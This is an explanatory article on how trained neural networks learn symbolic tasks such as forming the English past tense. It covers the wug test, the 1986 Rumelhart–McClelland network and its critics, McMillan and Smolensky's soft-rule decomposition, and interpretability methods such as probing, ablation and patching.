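# How trained neural networks solve symbolic tasks such as changing a verb's tense

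## Verb tense, rules and what it means to look inside a network

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units and the connections between them. Training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives the right answers, without anyone programming in a procedure for the task. Since the 1980s, researchers have trained networks on tasks that linguists and logicians describe with rules and symbols. The best-known is forming the English past tense, which the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to do in 1986.

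A child who is told that a man knows how to wug, and that he did it yesterday, will probably say that he "wugged". A trained network can produce the same form. The verb is invented, so neither can have memorised its past tense, but the answer alone does not show how either produced it. The child may have applied a rule or followed the pattern of similar verbs, such as "hugged" and "tugged". The network may have done either, or something that linguistics has no name for. To investigate, researchers can record every number inside the network, change any of them and run it again, which they cannot do with a child's brain.

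### The past tense and the wug test

Most English verbs form the past tense with -ed, which is pronounced in three ways. Verbs that end in a t or d sound take an extra syllable, as in "wanted" and "needed". Other verbs take a t sound if their last sound is voiceless, meaning it is made without vibrating the vocal cords ("walked", "kissed"), and a d sound if it is voiced ("jogged", "played").

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince pointed out that the same three variants appear outside the past tense, in adjectives made from nouns ("hooked", "long-nosed", "one-handed"), and that the -s of "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses" follows a parallel pattern. They therefore split the regular past into steps. One rule adds a d to the stem, and general sound rules of English then adjust the result, so "rip" plus d becomes "ript". The pattern also extends to sounds that English lacks.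 In an example they adapted from the linguist Morris Halle, a speaker who pronounces "Bach" the German way and uses it as a verb will form its past tense with t.

Irregular verbs don't form the past tense with the regular "-ed" ending. For example, "go" becomes "went" and "buy" becomes "bought". Keller, Mollica and colleagues count 150 to 180 of them in their course slides, *A Neural Network Model of the Past Tense*. The list has had no additions since "snuck" in the nineteenth century, while new regular verbs such as "google" keep appearing. Many irregular verbs fall into families, such as sing/sang and ring/rang, or blow/blew, grow/grew and throw/threw. These families have exceptions, since "cling" becomes "clung" but "bring" becomes "brought", and "swim" follows the same pattern as "sing" although it ends in a different sound. Even verbs that sound the same can have different past tenses,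 as when people *rang* a bell, *wrung* a cloth and *ringed* a city with artillery.

The standard test of whether someone has learned more than a list of words dates from 1958, when Jean Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, asked children aged four to seven to inflect invented words. A child may have memorised "witches", but a child who has just heard the word "gutch" and calls two of them "gutches" cannot have memorised that plural. The *wug test* is named after the wug, a birdlike animal on one of Berko's picture cards, whose plural she asked the children to give. Other cards showed men performing odd actions, and she asked what the men had done yesterday.

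On these cards 73% of the children said "ricked" and 78% gave an acceptable past of "bing", nearly always "binged". Only 33% said "motted" and 31% "bodded", although 73% could supply the real word "melted". Those who failed mostly repeated the stem, saying that yesterday he "bod". Whatever the children had learned covered the plain t and d endings but not yet the extra syllable. Half of the twelve adults in the study changed the vowel in "bing" to make "bang" or "bung", while only one child in 86 said "bang".

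### Lookup, analogy and rule

A *rule* here is an operation that applies to every member of a category, such as "add -ed to any verb stem". A *symbol* is an internal item that stands for something and that the system handles by its form alone, in the same way wherever it occurs. A *variable* is a slot that can hold any member of a category, such as "stem" in "past = stem + ed". Pinker and Prince illustrate why variables are useful with the many languages that form words by copying a stem, as if English made "dum-dum" from "dum". The instruction "copy the stem" is the same whatever sounds the stem contains. A learner without variables would have to learn the copying separately for each sound pattern.

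There are at least three ways to produce "walked", and they differ in how they handle invented verbs. *Lookup* retrieves a stored pair, walk and walked, so it has nothing to retrieve for an invented verb. *Analogy* finds stored verbs that resemble the new one and changes it in the same way, so it should work less well when the resemblance is weaker. A *rule* should apply equally to invented verbs that sound familiar and those that sound strange. The methods can also work together. In the account that Pinker and his colleagues favour, memory supplies the irregular forms, partly by analogy, and a stored form such as "went" blocks the rule that would otherwise produce "goed".

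Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, tested these predictions on adult speakers. Bybee and Moder had earlier found that people extend irregular patterns to new verbs that resemble existing ones. In their study, 44% of people turned "spling", which resembles "fling" and "cling", into "splung", while 24% turned "shink" into "shunk" and 7% turned "sid" into "sud". Prasada and Pinker found the same gradient for irregular patterns. But people readily added the regular ending both to "plip", which rhymes with "clip", "trip" and many other regular verbs, and to "ploamph", which breaks the sound rules of English.

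That looks like a rule at work, but this interpretation depends on a correction to the ratings. People did rate the pasts of the strange verbs lower. Prasada and Pinker attributed this to the strangeness of the stems and subtracted that effect. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, object that the subtraction may have removed a real effect of similarity. Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, avoided this problem by using invented stems that all sounded natural, and the ratings of regular pasts still varied with the sound of the stem. People gave especially high ratings to -ed pasts of verbs ending like "rush" or "laugh", a group with no irregular members in the study's corpus.

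McClelland and Patterson treat this result as evidence against rules, but Albright and Hayes drew nearly the opposite conclusion. A purely analogical model also failed on their data, because it favoured implausible forms based on only one similar verb. A large set of rules fitted the data best, with each rule covering verbs of a certain shape and carrying a confidence score. These rules are narrower than a single rule that applies to every verb stem, but they are still rules. Since they also produce graded answers, such answers alone are not evidence for analogy.

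Tests on *language models*, networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, have the same limitation. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented nouns in four languages. In English, the people averaged 84.8% and the model Mistral scored 100%. Some of the human errors were typos or real words substituted for the invented ones, so the gap is weak evidence that Mistral had learned the plural better than the people had. Overall, five of the six models were about as accurate as people, which is compatible with any mechanism that generalises.

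*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) compared people's choices of endings for invented adjectives with those of the language models GPT-J and GPT-4, and with those of simple programs that work by rule or by analogy. GPT-J matched the human choices less well than any of the simple programs, and GPT-4 matched them least well. A finer comparison like this can show that a model generalises differently from people, but it gives only indirect evidence about the steps the model uses to generalise.

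### Units, weights and layers

Each unit in a network takes on a number, its *activation*. Each connection has a strength, its *weight*, which may be negative. A unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function:

activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … − threshold)

In the simplest case, f turns the unit on if the sum exceeds the threshold and off otherwise. Six weights are then enough to choose the regular ending. Suppose one input unit is on when the verb's last sound is voiceless, and another is on when that sound is t or d.

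| Output unit | Weight from "voiceless" | Weight from "t or d" | Threshold | walk | jog | want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | +2 | −3 | 1 | 2, on | 0, off | −1, off |
| d | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2, off | 0, on | −4, off |
| extra syllable | 0 | +2 | 1 | 0, off | 0, off | 2, on |

This small network also gets "ploamph" and "Bach" right, because its two input units already stand for the categories that matter. If the inputs stood for whole words, a network using the same arithmetic could only memorise. Pinker and Prince make the general point that no learning system can find a pattern that the coding of its data leaves out.

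In a real network, training sets the weights. The network receives a stem, and a program compares its output with the correct past tense and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. If the d unit wrongly came on for "walk", the program would lower its weights from the active inputs. Most networks have one or more *hidden layers* of units between input and output. Training shapes the activations of these units, but nobody specifies what they should stand for. A layer's activations, written as a list of numbers, form a *vector*, and most attempts to look inside a network start from such vectors.

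Current language models are *transformers*. This outline of how they work follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). A transformer receives text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. Each layer of the model then adds to that vector, using two kinds of components. *Attention heads* copy information from some positions in the text to others, and *feed-forward layers* transform the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

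To continue the text "Today they walk. Yesterday they" with "walked", the model needs information about both the verb and the tense at the last position. One attention head might copy information about "walk" to that position and another might copy information about "yesterday". A feed-forward layer might then use the combination to raise the score of "walked". Because each part adds its output to the same running vector, researchers can calculate how much each one contributes directly to the final score of "walked".

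### Four ways to look inside

The simplest way to analyze a trained network is to *describe its activations*. For example, a researcher might run verbs through a network that has learned the past tenses of a few thousand of them, and find that one hidden unit is high for "sing", "ring" and "drink" and low for "walk" and "play". The unit seems to represent the "sing" family, but it may just as well respond to the short i in any verb, including "fill" and "miss". The reliability of the description therefore depends on the range of verbs tested.

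A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher labels a thousand verbs as regular or irregular, trains the probe on 800 of their hidden vectors and tests it on the other 200. If it gets 190 right, the vectors carry the distinction. Ferrando and colleagues discuss two limitations of this method. The probe may have learned the task itself instead of detecting a distinction already present in the network, so careful studies also train probes on scrambled labels. The network also may not use the information the probe finds.

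*Ablation* tests whether the network uses a particular unit. The researcher sets the unit to zero and runs the verbs again. If "sing" now yields "singed" while "walk" still yields "walked", the unit matters for verbs like "sing" but not for the regular ending. However, the unit may never be zero in normal operation, and the unusual value itself may cause the errors. Ablation can also miss a unit's role, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for its loss.

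*Patching*, or interchange intervention, replaces an activation with the one the network had on another input. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". If inserting an activation from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from Italy to France, that activation carried information about the country. For the past tense, one might copy the activations that seem to register a final t or d from the run on "want" into the run on "walk". If they do what they seem to do, the output will be "walk-id", in two syllables. No English speaker says this, but a program that tests whether the stem ends in t or d would produce it if someone set the test's result to yes.

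Kim and Lee (2026) combined such methods in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* to study how language models choose between "a" and "an". The choice depends on sound, not spelling ("an hour", "a university"), but language models receive only text. Kim and Lee trained a probe on the token vectors of ordinary words, where spelling and sound agree, and tested it on the exceptions. It classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 correctly in the three models studied. When they removed the single direction the probe relied on, a second probe did no better than chance on ordinary words.

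They then built 500 invented tokens and varied each one only along that direction. The models' preference moved from "a" towards "an" accordingly. This is a wug test that also manipulates the mechanism directly, and it makes memorising each word's article a poor explanation. Yet Kim and Lee say in a footnote that "rule-like" describes only the models' behaviour, and that their experiments were not designed to show whether the models apply a symbolic rule.

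### Implementation, elimination, revision

Pinker and Prince describe three ways a network might relate to a theory of rules and symbols. In the first, which they call implementational, the network is the hardware that runs the rules. Its parts carry out elementary operations, such as matching an input against memory, and the way they feed into one another mirrors the structure of the rules.

In the second, eliminative view, a description of the network replaces the symbolic theory, which survives at best as a useful approximation. This would break sharply with the usual understanding of computation, in which a program and a description of the chips running it are both exact accounts of what the computer does, at different levels.

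The third possibility, revisionist, lies between these. The network does contain items that stand for things and enter into regular operations, but they differ from the ones a linguist would have proposed and lead to different predictions about learning and breakdown. Rumelhart and McClelland presented their 1986 network as a case of elimination. Pinker and Prince, who thought the network failed as an account of English, judged it mostly a case of revision.

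Looking at a network's units is not enough to decide between the three. Pinker and Prince concede that one cannot easily point to rules inside a network, but reply that the same is true of the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems. They ask instead whether the network's states correspond to the intermediate states of the program as it runs, whether its stages of learning match the program's components being put in place, and whether damage removes one component at a time. Ablation can help answer the question about damage, and patching the one about intermediate states. Later researchers formally defined this correspondence between states as *causal abstraction*. In Pinker and Prince's own analysis, "rip" first gains a d, giving "ripd", and the d then becomes a t. A network that implements this analysis must have a state corresponding to "ripd", whereas a network that goes straight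 from the sound of "rip" to "ript" produces the same past tense without one.

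## The 1986 past-tense network of Rumelhart and McClelland

Rumelhart and McClelland built the past-tense network to try to explain a sequence of errors that children make. They described it in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1985), a technical report that became a chapter of the book *Parallel Distributed Processing* a year later. Young children often begin with correct forms such as "came" and "went". Later they also say "comed" and "goed", and over several years they return to the correct forms while still adding -ed to new verbs. Many psychologists took the errors as a sign that the child has found a rule and applies it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted a network to produce the same sequence without being given a rule.

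### From sounds to units

The network has 460 input units for the stem and 460 output units for the past tense. Every input unit connects to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, and there is no hidden layer.

The network's units are either on or off and have no order, whereas a word is a sequence of sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore borrowed an idea from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren and described each word by its overlapping triples of sounds, which they called *Wickelphones*. If A stands for the vowel of "came" and # for the edge of a word, "came" consists of #kA, kAm and Am#. With 35 sounds there are over 42,000 possible triples. A network with one unit per triple would need about two billion connections, and what it learned about one triple would not carry over to similar ones.

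They therefore described each sound by four properties:

- whether it is a vowel, a consonant that interrupts the airflow or one that lets it continue
- which subtype it belongs to, such as stop or nasal, or high or low vowel
- whether speakers make it at the front, middle or back of the mouth
- whether it is voiced or voiceless (for consonants), or long or short (for vowels).

A *Wickelfeature* combines one property from each of three neighbouring sounds. The triple kAm in "came" turns on sixteen of them, including "back, vowel, front" and "stop, vowel, nasal". Other words with similar sequences turn on some of the same units, so what the network learns about "came" affects them too. Rumelhart and McClelland kept 460 of the 1,210 possible Wickelfeatures to save computing time. They also blurred the coding by turning on most of the units that matched a triple in the middle and on one side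 but not the other. This increased the overlap between words and made the network generalise faster.

An output unit's total input does not decide directly whether the unit comes on, but sets the probability:

p(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold)/T))

A unit whose total equals its threshold turns on half the time. The constant T, called the temperature, controls how random the units are. This randomness lets the network give different answers for the same verb on different occasions. It also slows learning, so the regular verbs affect the irregular ones for longer.

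During training, if an output unit is off but should be on, a program adds 1 to the unit's weight from each active input and lowers the unit's threshold by 1. If the unit is wrongly on, the program does the reverse. Weights from inactive inputs do not change.

The active output units rarely correspond exactly to one word. A separate decoding network, which does not learn, therefore lets candidate words compete to account for the active units and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. In most tests, Rumelhart and McClelland supplied the candidates. For "give", these were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". They let the network produce any string of sounds only for new verbs, because this took 28 hours of computing for 86 verbs.

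### Training and results

Rumelhart and McClelland began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and showed each to the network ten times. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for 190 more passes. They kept 86 rarer verbs for testing.

The network did well on the first ten verbs. When the other 410 were added, its performance on the common irregular verbs fell, and for about twenty rounds it favoured forms like "gived" over forms like "gave". It then returned to favouring the correct forms, and by the end of training it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

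Pinker and Prince object that the training schedule caused this sequence. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first set and 80% of the second, and the errors began exactly when the second set was introduced. In transcripts of four children's speech, Pinker and Prince found that about half of the verbs were regular at every stage, with no rise before the errors started. Rumelhart and McClelland had acknowledged that their schedule exaggerated the change in a child's vocabulary. The simulation therefore shows that a sudden increase in regular verbs can produce such errors, but it doesn't show that children make them for that reason.

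Pinker and Prince also sketched a learner that uses rules and would make the same errors. It proposes a rule for each change it meets, merges rules that make the same change, strengthens a rule with every verb that fits it and lets the rules compete. Early on, "spoke" wins over "speaked", but as regular verbs accumulate, the general rule becomes strong enough to produce "speaked". The errors are therefore no evidence for or against the learner using rules.

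The network also reproduces a trend in children's errors, but it may do so by different steps. As children get older, errors like "ated" become more common relative to errors like "eated", and the network shows the same trend. In the network, "ated" is a blend of "ate" and "eated". But children also say "wenting" and "thoughting", which no blend of past-tense forms can produce. When the psychologist Stan Kuczaj gave children the stem in a sentence with "will", errors like "ated" almost disappeared. Pinker and Prince conclude that children sometimes mistake "ate" for a stem and add the regular ending to it.

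On the 86 new verbs, the network got 92% of the output units right for regular verbs and 84% for irregular ones. Its answers for "weep" and "cling" included "wept" and "clung" as well as "weeped" and "clinged". It did less well on the 72 regular verbs when it was free to produce any string. Rumelhart and McClelland required an answer to reach a strength of 0.2. For 48 of the verbs, only the correct form reached it, and for six, including "jump" and "soak", no answer did. The other 18 had at least one wrong answer above that level, such as "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "stepted" for "step".

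Rumelhart and McClelland report a correct answer for 60 of the 66 verbs that had any answer, since 12 of the 18 doubtful verbs also had the correct form above 0.2. Pinker and Prince instead count all 18 as errors and add the six verbs without an answer, which gives 24 failures out of 72. The network's strongest answer was correct for 55 of the 72 verbs, or 76%. That is far better than a list of memorised pairs could do, but worse than an adult English speaker, who would get nearly all of these verbs right.

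### The rule of 78

The full network has too many weights to read, so Rumelhart and McClelland also trained a version with eight input and eight output units and printed all 64 weights. Each input pattern turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and one of units 7 and 8, which gives 18 patterns. Under the *rule of 78*, the output keeps the first two units and swaps 7 and 8, so 247 (units 2, 4 and 7) becomes 248, and 168 becomes 167. The only exception is 147, which stays the same.

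Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on only two patterns, the exception and the regular pair 258 to 257, presenting each 20 times. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. The table shows the results for output unit 7, which should be on for the exception. The last two columns are calculated from the printed weights, using a threshold of 0 and the temperature of 15 used for the small network.

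| Training so far | Weight from 1 | Weight from 4 | Weight from 7 | Total for 147 | Chance that unit 7 is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patterns, 20 exposures | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 92% |
| All 18 patterns, 10 exposures | 11 | 11 | −35 | −13 | 30% |
| All 18 patterns, 40 exposures | 20 | 22 | −50 | −8 | 37% |
| All 18 patterns, 500 exposures | 71 | 70 | −92 | 49 | 96% |

The network learns the exception, loses it when training adds the regular patterns, and eventually relearns it with different weights, because it now has to store the regular patterns too. At first, input 7 helps to turn on output 7. By the end, input 7 strongly inhibits output 7, as the rule requires, and inputs 1 and 4 together outweigh that inhibition.

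The rule and the exception can share weights. In a simpler example invented here, output unit 7 has a weight of 2 from input 1, 2 from input 4, −3 from input 7 and 3 from input 8. Its other weights and its threshold are 0.

| Input | Total | Output unit 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 147 (exception) | 2 + 2 − 3 = +1 | on |
| 157 | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | off |
| 247 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | off |
| 257 | 0 + 0 − 3 = −3 | off |
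| 258 | 0 + 0 + 3 = +3 | on |

No single weight holds the exception, because inputs 1 and 4 overcome the −3 only together. Setting the weight from either input to zero would make 147 regular and leave the other 17 patterns correct. A researcher who ablated only one of these weights might therefore wrongly conclude that it stored the exception.

The trained weights are more entangled than the invented ones, because learning the exception also changed the weights that carry the rule. When Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on the rule alone, output unit 7 had weights of −50 from input 7 and 51 from input 8, and the rest were close to zero. With the exception included, these became −92 and 106, and inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6 each acquired a weight of about −28. These changes keep the output correct for regular patterns such as 157 and 247 despite the large weights from inputs 1 and 4.

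A single layer of weights cannot store every set of exceptions. Suppose that 257 also kept its 7, while 157 and 247 stayed regular. Writing w₁ for the weight from input 1, and so on, unit 7 would need:

w₁ + w₄ + w₇ and w₂ + w₅ + w₇ above the threshold

w₁ + w₅ + w₇ and w₂ + w₄ + w₇ below the threshold

Both lines add up to the same total, w₁ + w₂ + w₄ + w₅ + 2w₇, so no weights can satisfy them all. A hidden unit that came on only for 1 and 4 together, and another for 2 and 5, would solve the problem. The verb network has no hidden units, but each Wickelfeature already stands for a combination of properties, so the input includes some of the combinations that hidden units would otherwise have to detect.

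### The claim about rules

Rumelhart and McClelland propose that a mechanism can follow a regular pattern even though "the rules themselves are not written in explicit form anywhere in the mechanism". They compare this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other. A rule can describe that shape even though the wax doesn't contain the rule.

Rumelhart and McClelland accept that rules describe fairly closely how people speak. But they deny that a child has to discover those rules or decide whether a verb is regular, since the network uses one procedure for every verb. They also deny that the network is a list of stored pairs. Similar verbs share weights and reinforce each other, and the weights do not represent the irregular verbs "in any separable way".

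Rumelhart and McClelland designed the verb network without writing any rules into it, but the small network suggests that training can create something that works as a rule. After training on the regular patterns alone, the small network's weights of −50 and 51 swap 7 and 8 whatever the other two digits are. This operation applies to a whole category, even though it isn't written explicitly anywhere in the network. Rumelhart and McClelland argued mainly from the verb network's design and its answers, and researchers only later decomposed its weights to look for separate rules.

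### What the sound coding leaves out

Several of Pinker and Prince's objections concern the coding of words as triples. In the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same triples: #al, alb, lba, bal and al#. The input units record which triples occur but not how often, so the two words produce the same input and the network cannot learn to distinguish them.

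The coding also hides similarities between words. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds. Sounds often swap like this as languages change, as when English "brid" became "bird" and "thrid" became "third". Breaking the triples into Wickelfeatures helps only a little, because changing "brid" to "bird" still replaces as many units as changing it to "blud".

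Even adding a sound to the end of a word is awkward for the network. To turn "kill" into "killed", it must replace the triple il# with ild and ld#. Because it can't simply leave the stem alone and attach a d, it must learn to reproduce the stem as well as add the ending, which helps to explain how "mail" could become "membled".

At the same time, the network could easily learn rules that no human language has. Reversing a word, so that "pit" becomes "tip" and "brag" becomes "garb", requires a strong weight from each triple to its mirror image. This is as easy to learn as copying a word, which requires a strong weight from each triple to itself. Pinker and Prince argue that a theory of human language should explain why languages copy stems but never reverse them.

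The failures with *albal* and "slit" come from this particular coding, and later networks that take in a word one sound at a time do not depend on it. The point about reversal applies more widely, since any sufficiently flexible learner can learn patterns that languages never use. But it counts against the network only as a model of people, because a network that had learned to reverse every word would still have learned a rule.

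Lachter and Bever (1988), in *The Relation between Linguistic Structure and Associative Theories of Language Learning*, object that networks of this kind have built-in representations based on linguistic rules, and that other arbitrary design choices make them imitate the effect of rules. The past-tense network's coding, for example, already marks sounds as voiced or voiceless, the distinction that decides between the t and d endings. Pinker and Prince credit Lachter and Bever with a similar point about blurring. Blurring turns on units that share the middle of a triple, which partly restores the single sound as a unit of the coding after the triples had broken it up.

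Rumelhart and McClelland say they chose a coding that would make the regularities easy to find. This weakens any claim that the network discovered the sound pattern of English from nothing. But the network still had to learn from examples which sounds go with which endings, so they did not build in the past-tense rule. A theory with explicit rules would also have to start from some description of the sounds.

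Lachter and Bever also conclude that networks in general are poorly suited to acquiring structure, and are more useful for modelling how people form associations between structures that the mind already represents in some other way. One model with hand-made features cannot establish this; that would require showing that networks without such features fail to develop the structure themselves.

### Stems, words and variables

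The most general objection is that the network has no variable for "stem". Pinker and Prince point out that it learns only links between particular sounds. If a new verb shares too few sounds with the training verbs, the network may not activate the regular ending strongly enough.

In the first phase of the small network's training, inputs 3 and 6 were never on, so all the weights from them stayed at zero. Learning to copy a 1 and a 2 did not teach the network to copy a 3. After training on all 18 patterns, it copied the first digit through three separate weights of 64, 63 and 64, which were almost equal because the training treated the three digits alike. A single instruction with a variable, "keep the first digit", would cover all three.

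Pinker and Prince suspect that the lack of a variable also explains the missing answers for "jump" and "soak", although they admit that the cause is hard to reconstruct. The evidence for this is weak, because according to Rumelhart and McClelland, the correct past tense was among several candidates with a strength of about 0.1. The network had found the ending but could not select it over the competing answers.

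The network also represents words only by their sounds. "Ring" and "wring" turn on the same input units, so it cannot systematically give them different past tenses. It cannot handle verbs made from nouns either, since these take the regular ending even when they sound like irregular verbs. In baseball, a batter whose fly ball is caught has "flied out", not "flown out", and a hockey player has "high-sticked" an opponent.

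Adding the verb's meaning to the input would separate "ring" from "wring", but Pinker and Prince argue that the input should instead identify the word and how it was formed. "Come" has dozens of meanings, and its past tense is "came" in all of them, while "flied out" depends on the verb having come from a noun. Networks in general could receive this information, so the objection is to its absence from the 1986 network. It is harder to say whether networks could learn to use the information as a rule does.

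### The exchange of 2002

The two sides had moved closer on irregular verbs by 2002, when they debated the past tense again in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In *The Past and Future of the Past Tense*, Pinker and Ullman still argue that people remember irregular forms and use a rule for regular ones, but they accept that the memory is partly associative, much like a network.

McClelland and Patterson reply that many of the old objections concern one early model. Its coding of sounds and its single layer were simplifications, and later networks changed both. A network can also take account of meaning. They defend the idea that a single system handles all verbs, with many influences that vary in strength.

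They also argue that Pinker and Ullman's division wastes information. Irregular forms such as "kept", "said" and "told" are nearly regular, since they preserve most of the stem and end in t or d. If memory alone supplies "kept", the rule that adds the ending to "walk" plays no part in producing it. A single network can use the same weights for these endings as for regular verbs, as the 1986 network already did. It did better on pairs like feel/felt than on pairs like come/came, which Rumelhart and McClelland attribute to the ending that "felt" shares with regular verbs.

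Pinker and Ullman answer that the dispute is about whether the mind combines a symbol for the stem with a symbol for the ending, not whether such influences vary in strength. Better sound coding and higher accuracy cannot settle whether a network combines symbols in this way.

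## Splitting a network's weights into separate rules

Rumelhart and McClelland held that the weights of their past-tense network did not store the irregular verbs separately. But McMillan and Smolensky, at the University of Colorado, believed that rules were "implicitly present, although inaccessible" in the weights. In *Analyzing a connectionist model as a system of soft rules* (1988), they trained a copy of the network with software from Rumelhart and McClelland and tried to extract the rules.

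### Eleven soft rules

McMillan and Smolensky took their rules from linguistics. Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin had sorted English verbs into eleven classes, eight irregular and three regular, by their sounds and by how they form the past tense. One irregular class contains verbs that do not change, such as "beat" and "cut". In such an account, each verb is marked with its class, and each class has its own rule or rules.

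A network without hidden layers has a single table of weights, or *matrix*, with a row for each output unit and a column for each input unit. McMillan and Smolensky used two methods to train eleven new matrices of the same size as the original, one for each class of verbs. They called these *soft rule matrices*.

In the *exclusive* regime, each matrix is trained only on verbs of its own class. The matrix for unchanging verbs learns the past tense of "cut", but its training doesn't determine what it does with "walk". Given a verb from another class, it usually produces features common in its own class. Unlike a linguist's rule, an exclusive matrix has no condition limiting where it applies, so it acts on every verb.

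The *null* regime adds the missing condition. Each matrix learns its own class as before, but it also trains on all the other training verbs, for which the target is a total input of zero at every output unit. When a unit's total misses this target, the program corrects the weights in steps of 1, as in the original training. McMillan and Smolensky treat the threshold as one more weight, so when the total is zero, the unit is as likely to be on as off and the matrix has no influence in either direction.

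This is why simply adding the null matrices together should work. When the network receives a verb, the total input to an output unit is the sum of what each matrix would have sent to it alone:

total from the summed matrix = total from matrix 1 + total from matrix 2 + … + total from matrix 11

If the verb is "cut" and training has fully succeeded, ten of these totals are zero. The unit then receives only the total from the matrix for unchanging verbs, which gives the correct past tense. With exclusive matrices, the result is not guaranteed to be correct, because the other ten may add nonzero totals for "cut".

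In practice, the zeros were approximate. Training failed to settle when the target was too strict, so McMillan and Smolensky stopped correcting a unit once its total was within 850 of zero. They considered this acceptable because a unit's total is usually large. Still, ten matrices that all erred in the same direction could shift a unit's total by up to 8,500.

### How well the sums performed

McMillan and Smolensky also combined the matrices by *linear regression*. They multiplied each matrix by a coefficient, added the results, and chose the eleven coefficients that minimized the squared differences between the individual weights in this sum and those in the original network.

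To score the results, they used a measure that Rumelhart and McClelland had introduced, which they call *feature match*:

feature match = 1 − (share of "on" units missed + share of "off" units wrongly turned on)

A network that misses 10% of the units that should be on, and turns on 5% of those that should be off, scores 0.85. A network that sets its units at random scores about 0. At scores of 0.50 to 0.60, the decoding network still tends to rank the correct past tense above any other candidate, but often only slightly. Above about 0.65, the margin becomes large.

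| Training regime | Original network | Class matrices on their own verbs (average) | Sum fitted by regression | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Null | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

For the exclusive regime, this report uses the figures in the paper's table, which are 0.62 for regression and 0.54 for the plain sum. The paper's text swaps them. Both figures are near the lower limit of what the decoding network can use, so the conclusion is the same either way.

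Only the plain sum of the null matrices did well. It scored 0.87, a level at which McMillan and Smolensky expect the decoding network to produce the correct past tense consistently, with few and weak alternatives. They calculated all the scores on training verbs, so the results do not show how the summed network would treat an invented verb, for which none of the eleven matrices has learned whether to act.

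### Many weights for one mapping

The score of 0.87 shows that eleven soft rules can add up to a working past-tense network, but not that the original network is such a sum. McMillan and Smolensky trained the successful sum's matrices from scratch instead of fitting them to the original network's weights. The sums they did fit to those weights performed much worse.

They explain that infinitely many matrices turn the same stems into the same past tenses, and training produces just one of them. A combination can therefore work badly even if its weights are close to the original ones, or work well with very different weights.

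The small network that learned the rule of 78 shows how this is possible. The first row below repeats the weights into output unit 7 from the invented example in the previous section. The second row adds 5 to the weights from inputs 1 to 3 and subtracts 5 from the weights from inputs 4 to 6.

| Input unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
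| Changed weights | 7 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −5 | −5 | −3 | 3 |

Every pattern turns on one of inputs 1 to 3 and one of inputs 4 to 6, so the changes cancel out and the two sets of weights give the same total for all 18 patterns. But ablating the weight from input 1, by setting it to zero, has different effects on the two sets. In the original set, it affects only the exception, 147. In the changed set, it also makes the output wrong for 148, 158 and 168.

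The full 1986 network has more freedom of this kind. Each output unit has 460 weights, and the 420 training verbs fix at most 420 totals. That leaves at least 40 independent ways to change the weights without altering the total for any training verb.

The regression coefficients are also evidence against treating the plain sum as a description of the original weights. In the null regime, the average coefficients for irregular and regular classes were almost the same, with a ratio of 1.01. If all eleven coefficients had been equal, the fitted sum would have been the plain sum multiplied by a constant. Since the fitted sum scored 0.52 and the plain sum 0.87, either the coefficients varied a lot within the two groups, or the constant was so small that the units behaved almost randomly. In both cases, the plain sum is a poor match for the original weights.

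The argument for adding null matrices does not depend on the verbs in a class having anything in common. It would work equally well for verbs split alphabetically into eleven groups, as long as training could meet the targets. McMillan and Smolensky did not test arbitrary groups for comparison, so their result is not evidence that the network divides verbs as Bybee and Slobin do.

They conclude that one can describe the network's knowledge in four "approximately equivalent" ways:

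- as a network with no rules
- as a network whose weights are the sum of eleven matrices, each handling a different part of the input
- as eleven separate rules that do not interact, each implemented by a network
- as a single system that combines eleven rules, which apply independently and in parallel.

The last three descriptions concern the same eleven matrices, and the argument about zero totals connects them. Their only link to the original network is that the matrices and the network give mostly the same answers on the training verbs.

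McMillan and Smolensky called their work a bare beginning. They wanted methods that find the rules automatically, without classes supplied by a linguist, and that work for networks with hidden units. Hidden units make the problem harder because each one applies a nonlinear function to its total input, so adding two weight matrices no longer simply adds their effects on the output.

### Starting from the trained weights

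Since 2025, researchers have pursued both of these aims by developing a method called *parameter decomposition*. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are weights. Researchers search for pieces that add up to the finished network's weights, rather than training new matrices.

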